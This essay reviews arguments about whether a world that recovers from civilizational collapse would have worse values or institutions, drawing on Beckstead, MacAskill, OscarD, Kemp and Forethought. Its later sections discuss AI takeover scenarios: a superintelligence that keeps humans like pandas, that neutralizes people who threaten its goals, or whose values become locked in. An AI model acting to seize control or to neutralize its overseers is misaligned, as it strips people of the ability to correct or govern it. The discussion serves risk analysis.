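Belfield's third claim is that a recovered world might have much worse ethical and political systems than ours. Researchers have studied this far less than the odds of rebuilding. *fruit picking as an existential risk* says that very little work on the aftermath of catastrophes covers anything beyond the chance of eventual recovery. In the worked example, Belfield's claim is about *d*, the average shortfall of a recovered world. The same post says that a catastrophe could be worse than extinction, for instance if the survivors' descendants built a world so cruel that an empty one would be better. In that case, *d* would be above 100%.

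### The case that a recovered world would be worse

Nick Beckstead made an early and detailed case against the view that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction with its long-term prospects largely intact. He did so in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), a GiveWell blog post on the thinking behind the Open Philanthropy Project's work on catastrophes.

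Beckstead's argument starts from how unusual the last few centuries have been. Democracy and religious tolerance spread, countries abolished slavery, women gained rights, and violence per person fell to its lowest level in history. He knows of no comparable period, and scholars disagree even about what caused the Industrial Revolution. The historian David Christian told him that some very general features of industrialization, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable in a species that can pass on so much knowledge. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought that without Europe's peculiar scientific culture, no other country would ever have developed computers or antibiotics. Beckstead guesses that scholars agree even less about the causes of social progress. He compares humanity to a sapling. If it lost 40% of its branches, an owner who knew little about saplings couldn't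 be confident that it would still grow into a redwood.

Beckstead also suggests how a catastrophe might stop progress, since ignorance of this kind doesn't show that it would. A disaster that hit open societies hardest would shift power towards authoritarian ones, whose culture might then spread and become permanent. States might go back to fighting one another while weapons kept improving. (During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons program.) Less careful people might also end up making the most dangerous inventions. He thinks advanced AI would be much riskier if scientists built it in a violent world under an authoritarian regime.

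Beckstead still considers a full recovery significantly more likely than not. But he argues that disasters killing hundreds of millions of people are much more likely than extinction, so even a small chance of permanent damage from them matters. To use figures that aren't his, if such disasters were 20 times as likely as extinction and each had a 5% chance of ending humanity's long-run potential, they would threaten that potential as much as extinction does. Beckstead says only that the two risks are roughly comparable.

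William MacAskill reached a similar view in 2025 in *How to Make the Future Better*, a Forethought essay on improving the future if humanity survives. He expects a catastrophe to make democracy less common, because it might destroy existing democracies and because he thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect from "a reroll of history". He also expects the culture that follows to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open-minded about morality. The essay gives each point only a sentence or so and offers no evidence about how people's values changed after past disasters, so these claims are best read as informed guesses.

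MacAskill thinks disasters do teach people to be careful, but only to a limited extent, since the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. Beckstead adds that the lessons tend to be narrow: the 1918 flu strengthens the case for preparing for pandemics, but not for reducing the risk from nuclear weapons. Soeren Mindermann, commenting on the post, suggested that people might learn a broader lesson from a disaster caused by a failure of coordination. Beckstead doubted it, because the many wars caused by such failures have done little to help countries cooperate on climate change. The founding of the United Nations in 1945 is probably a better example for Mindermann's side.

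### Would democracy survive or return?

*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (OscarD 2026), written in September 2025 and posted on the EA Forum the following March, replies to both Beckstead and MacAskill. Its main objection is that a nuclear war would devastate Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East as well as the United States and Europe, while the southern countries where farming could best continue, such as Australia and New Zealand, are unusually democratic. These countries are also far from the likely targets, the ocean keeps their coasts warmer, and those that normally export food have some to spare.

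This is a good answer to the claim that a nuclear winter would destroy democracies in particular. It doesn't apply to an engineered pandemic, which might spare whichever countries closed their borders first. A democratic country could also survive without remaining a democracy. A government that had to ration food for ten years and turn away boatloads of refugees might well suspend elections. OscarD accepts that democracy might disappear at first, but expects people in Australia or New Zealand to remember it and want it back if rebuilding takes decades or centuries. The memory would probably fade over thousands of years. Even Jehn's shortest estimate, 500 years, is near the limit of what this argument can cover.

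To see how often democracy arises without that memory, OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilizations and score each on how democratic it was and how far its democracy could be traced to an earlier one. OscarD then quickly checked the borderline cases by hand. Democracy seems to have arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America, and in Tlaxcala, a state in what is now central Mexico. OscarD concluded that if a collapse left more than a few dozen independent societies, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements.

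A rough calculation supports this. If each society has a 4 in 74 chance of becoming democratic, and *n* societies develop independently, then

**chance of at least one democracy = 1 − (70/74)ⁿ**

With 12 societies the chance is about 49%, and with 36 it is about 86%. However, the expected number of democracies among the 36 is only about two. That world would be much less democratic than the present one, which supports MacAskill's view of how common democracy would be. OscarD agrees with him that a post-collapse world would probably be less democratic than today's.

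OscarD calls the count "weak evidence" because it is hard to judge how democratic an ancient society was, whether its democracy arose independently, and what either would imply about the future. Many of the 74 civilizations borrowed from one another, so they are not 74 independent trials. Democracy might also have appeared around the time of industrialization whether or not anyone remembered Athens, in which case we can learn little from ancient examples. Athens also kept slaves and denied women the vote, so a society could count as a democracy on this list and still be much worse than ours by Beckstead's standards.

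The reply is stronger on which society would come to dominate. If many isolated communities survived, the first to industrialize would have an enormous advantage over the rest. OscarD cites *Why Nations Fail*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for the view that inclusive political institutions help economies grow in the long run. Two democracies among 36 societies might then be enough for a democracy to dominate. But an elected government may help growth without being necessary for it. Britain industrialized when only a small minority of its men could vote, and China later did so under one-party rule.

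OscarD expects a recovered world's values to be about as good as ours. Ruthless people might do best in the first months, when survival could depend on looting, but over the years that followed, cooperative communities would probably do better. Some of today's moral beliefs, such as that slavery is wrong, would also pass to later generations. OscarD's view is no better supported than MacAskill's pessimism. The sign of *d* is therefore open, though a worse world is perhaps slightly more likely because today's level of democracy is so unusual.

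### Worse by whose standard?

Luke Kemp, who wrote the chapter before Belfield's in *How Worlds Collapse*, has argued that collapse was often good for ordinary people. In his book *Goliath's Curse*, he points out that most written accounts of collapse come from the rulers, priests and landowners who had the most to lose. A slave in a Roman mine in Spain might have seen it differently. In many places, people's height and health improved after the Bronze Age empires fell, which suggests they kept more food once nobody was taking it.

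Kemp's "Goliaths" are societies in which a few people dominate the rest. They tend to grow where a resource such as grain is easy to see, store and steal, where a few people control the weapons, and where everyone else has nowhere to go. After a collapse that emptied most of the planet, a farmer with a bad ruler could leave. But survivors would still have grain, and probably guns. In Kemp's account of early settlements, hierarchy often returned gradually after a collapse. So survivors' grandchildren might live more freely than subjects of an empire, but the society that eventually rebuilt industry might still be another Goliath.

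The Black Death gives some support to the hopeful half of this. Colin Rust, another commenter on Beckstead's post, noted that the shortage of workers raised wages in western Europe and helped end serfdom there. But landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened serfdom over the following centuries, so a shortage of workers doesn't free people by itself. Kemp also recognises that the fall of Rome hurt many of its inhabitants, who had come to depend on distant markets. People today depend on such markets far more than Romans did.

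Whether the recovered society counts as worse also depends on what one values. Beckstead says he judges progress by "utilitarian-type values", roughly the total amount of well-being, and would prefer a future that includes settling space. *Democratising Risk* traces much of the field to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines such ideas with hopes for technologically enhanced successors to humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote one of the field's founding definitions of existential risk. It classes a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

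Their demand that researchers openly acknowledge their moral and empirical assumptions is easy to accept here, because the answer depends so much on those assumptions. If the world recovered as a set of peaceful farming republics and never returned to industry, someone who values equality might prefer it to the present world, but someone who wants trillions of people living among the stars would consider it almost a total loss. Belfield's phrase "future progress" leaves unclear which kind of progress he means.

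*Liberalism Forever* (2026) suggests a partial way around this. It argues that choosing good institutions may matter more than imagining the best final state of the world, because institutions can make disaster more or less likely. People who disagree about the ideal future may still agree that citizens should be able to remove a bad government. That is also a moral assumption, but more people share it than share Beckstead's. Nobody knows whether democracies are better at avoiding extinction, which is a separate, factual question.

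### AI as a cause of collapse

Belfield's summary of the chapter does not mention AI, but AI is central to the later arguments about recovered worlds. OscarD's scenario begins with a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The country that is behind starts a war out of fear, and the war escalates until a large share of the world's nuclear weapons have exploded over cities. After a severe nuclear winter, fewer than a billion people are left.

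In this scenario, the value of a recovered world affects what governments should do beforehand. Sabotaging a rival's AI project might allow more time to make AI safe but also make war more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that sabotage lowers the chance of a permanent AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a civilizational collapse by 5. In the worked example, a collapse loses 24% of long-run value if *d* is 20%, so the extra risk of war loses 1.2 points, less than the 2 gained, and the sabotage looks worthwhile. If *d* is 50%, a collapse loses 52.5% and the extra risk loses about 2.6 points, so the sabotage no longer looks worthwhile. This calculation leaves out billions of deaths, which many people would find decisive on their own. Other policies avoid the trade-off. OscarD mentions talks between the United States and China on AI standards, which could reduce both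 risks. MacAskill suggests that the United States could promise to share the benefits of advanced AI and respect other countries' sovereignty, so that they would have less reason to race.

A war between states is only one possibility. MacAskill's list of future catastrophes includes failed attempts by AI systems to take over, as well as new weapons that AI helps people invent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* describes a slower route through infrastructure failures. Communications need electricity, and food distribution needs both. If an AI failure knocked out communications, repair crews would struggle to coordinate, which would prolong the outage and spread it to other services. Models of connected networks produce similar cascades, but a real power grid has backups and people who can improvise, so the models don't show that a local failure would bring down civilization, let alone permanently.

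Unlike other collapses, one caused by AI, such as through a war over superintelligence, would teach survivors about the technology that their descendants might build again. This gives some hope despite Beckstead's objection to warning shots, which was that each disaster teaches people only about disasters of the same kind. But the lesson would have to last as long as rebuilding took, and survivors might conclude that they had lost because they were too slow.

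### How temporary values could become permanent

One objection to worrying about *d* is that bad values fade, so a harsh century after a collapse would hardly matter over a billion years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) opens with a general form of this objection, that the effects of what people do now will eventually "wash out."

Advanced AI is the main reason to doubt that they would. Dictators have always died, and their successors have often changed course. But an AI system that doesn't age could enforce a law indefinitely, as MacAskill points out. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that people might live indefinitely and edit their own beliefs, so a zealot could choose never to doubt again. New inventions have often disrupted existing powers, but there may be few left to make once technology approaches its limits. The result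 would be lock-in, in which particular values or institutions become permanent or nearly so.

David Denkenberger applied this to collapse in a comment on OscarD's post. He wrote that even if democracy and good values would eventually return, a global totalitarian regime might take over first and make itself permanent. Or people with temporarily worse values might pass them on to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans can), and those values could then be locked in. A worldwide tyranny would need modern communications and surveillance, so the danger of one would grow as people rebuilt.

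The outcome therefore depends on whether values recover before AI does. After a mild collapse, engineers and some chip factories might survive, and people could be building advanced AI again while the fear and mistrust were still fresh. After a deep collapse, they would have centuries or millennia to improve their institutions, but they would have forgotten much about ours. Mindermann suggested that the extra time might be an advantage, since societies could mature before they faced the most dangerous technologies. Beckstead saw no reason to expect that a catastrophe would delay technology more than social progress. This is probably the most important disagreement about *d*, and we can't settle it from history because no society has lost advanced technology on this scale and then rebuilt it.

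A recovered world also has to be compared with our own future, which may itself go badly. MacAskill fears that a single country or company could dominate the world by controlling superintelligence, even without a collapse. Suppose the present world has a 30% chance of losing all its long-run value through lock-in, and a recovered world has a 44% chance. If they are otherwise equal, the recovered world is worth 56/70 of ours, so *d* is 20%. If the recovered world's chance of lock-in were 20%, *d* would be about −14%. An argument that recovered societies would often fall into permanent tyranny is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how likely ours is to do the same.

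Rules that expire are one possible protection in either world. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should lapse after 19 years, and the example of Intelsat, an international satellite project that began under temporary agreements. Its member countries began negotiating permanent terms after five years. A recovering society could make its first AI laws temporary too, if those in power were willing to let them expire.

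### Recovery without human control

An AI catastrophe could also leave people alive in a world with working factories, but permanently without any say in how that world is run. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to the conservation of giant pandas. If a superintelligent AI took control, kept some humans alive as we do pandas, and created a future with almost no value, that would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity had not gone extinct.

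*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* counts the permanent loss of meaningful human agency as a third outcome, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. People have meaningful agency if their institutions can set the important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, even if they don't supervise every machine. Handing decisions to AI for a while or depending on it heavily is not a permanent loss, as long as people have a realistic way to take back control.

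Suppose that after an AI-caused catastrophe humanity has a 99% chance of avoiding extinction, a 96% chance of avoiding permanent collapse and a 70% chance of keeping or regaining control. The chance of avoiding all three losses is then between 65% and 70%, depending on how much the losses overlap. Someone who considered only survival and rebuilding would estimate it at 95% or more.

The paper's full accounting, in simpler notation, is

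**existential risk = C × (1 − Q) + G**

Here *C* is the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe, *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three permanent losses once it has happened, and *G* is the chance of suffering one of them without that catastrophe. *G* matters because people could lose control gradually, and stored seed or shallow coal would not help with that. Governments and companies might hand over one decision after another because AI made them better or more cheaply, until nobody could take them back.

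*Q* can also be misleading on its own. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a catastrophe from which humanity would recover and a 2% chance of one from which it wouldn't, so *Q* is 80%. A policy that cut these chances to 4% and 1.5% would make the world safer, but *Q* would fall to about 73% because the recoverable risk would shrink by a larger proportion. Belfield doesn't assign probabilities to any of these terms, and he insists that anyone who calls a loss permanent must explain why people could never undo it.

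After an AI catastrophe, recovery might fail because the AI actively prevents it, whereas a nuclear winter would end on its own. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whom Beckstead quotes, warned that a superintelligence could seek out and neutralize people who threatened its goals. Carl Shulman, in a comment on Beckstead's post, thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to end humanity than to end technological civilization. In that case, the long-run loss would come mainly from the AI civilization being worth less than what might have existed instead.

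How much would be lost depends on the AI. MacAskill thinks that an AI with some concern for people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth while it used the resources of other star systems, and that an AI civilization might be valuable in its own right. If so, losing control would be less bad than the panda comparison suggests, though many people would still consider it a catastrophe.

It is harder to see how an AI could both destroy industry and permanently prevent survivors from recovering. AI systems need electricity, chips and machines that can replace worn-out parts. If a collapse ended the supply of these, the AI would eventually stop working unless it could run its own factories. If it could, industrial civilization would not have collapsed, and people would have to regain control of it instead of rebuilding it.
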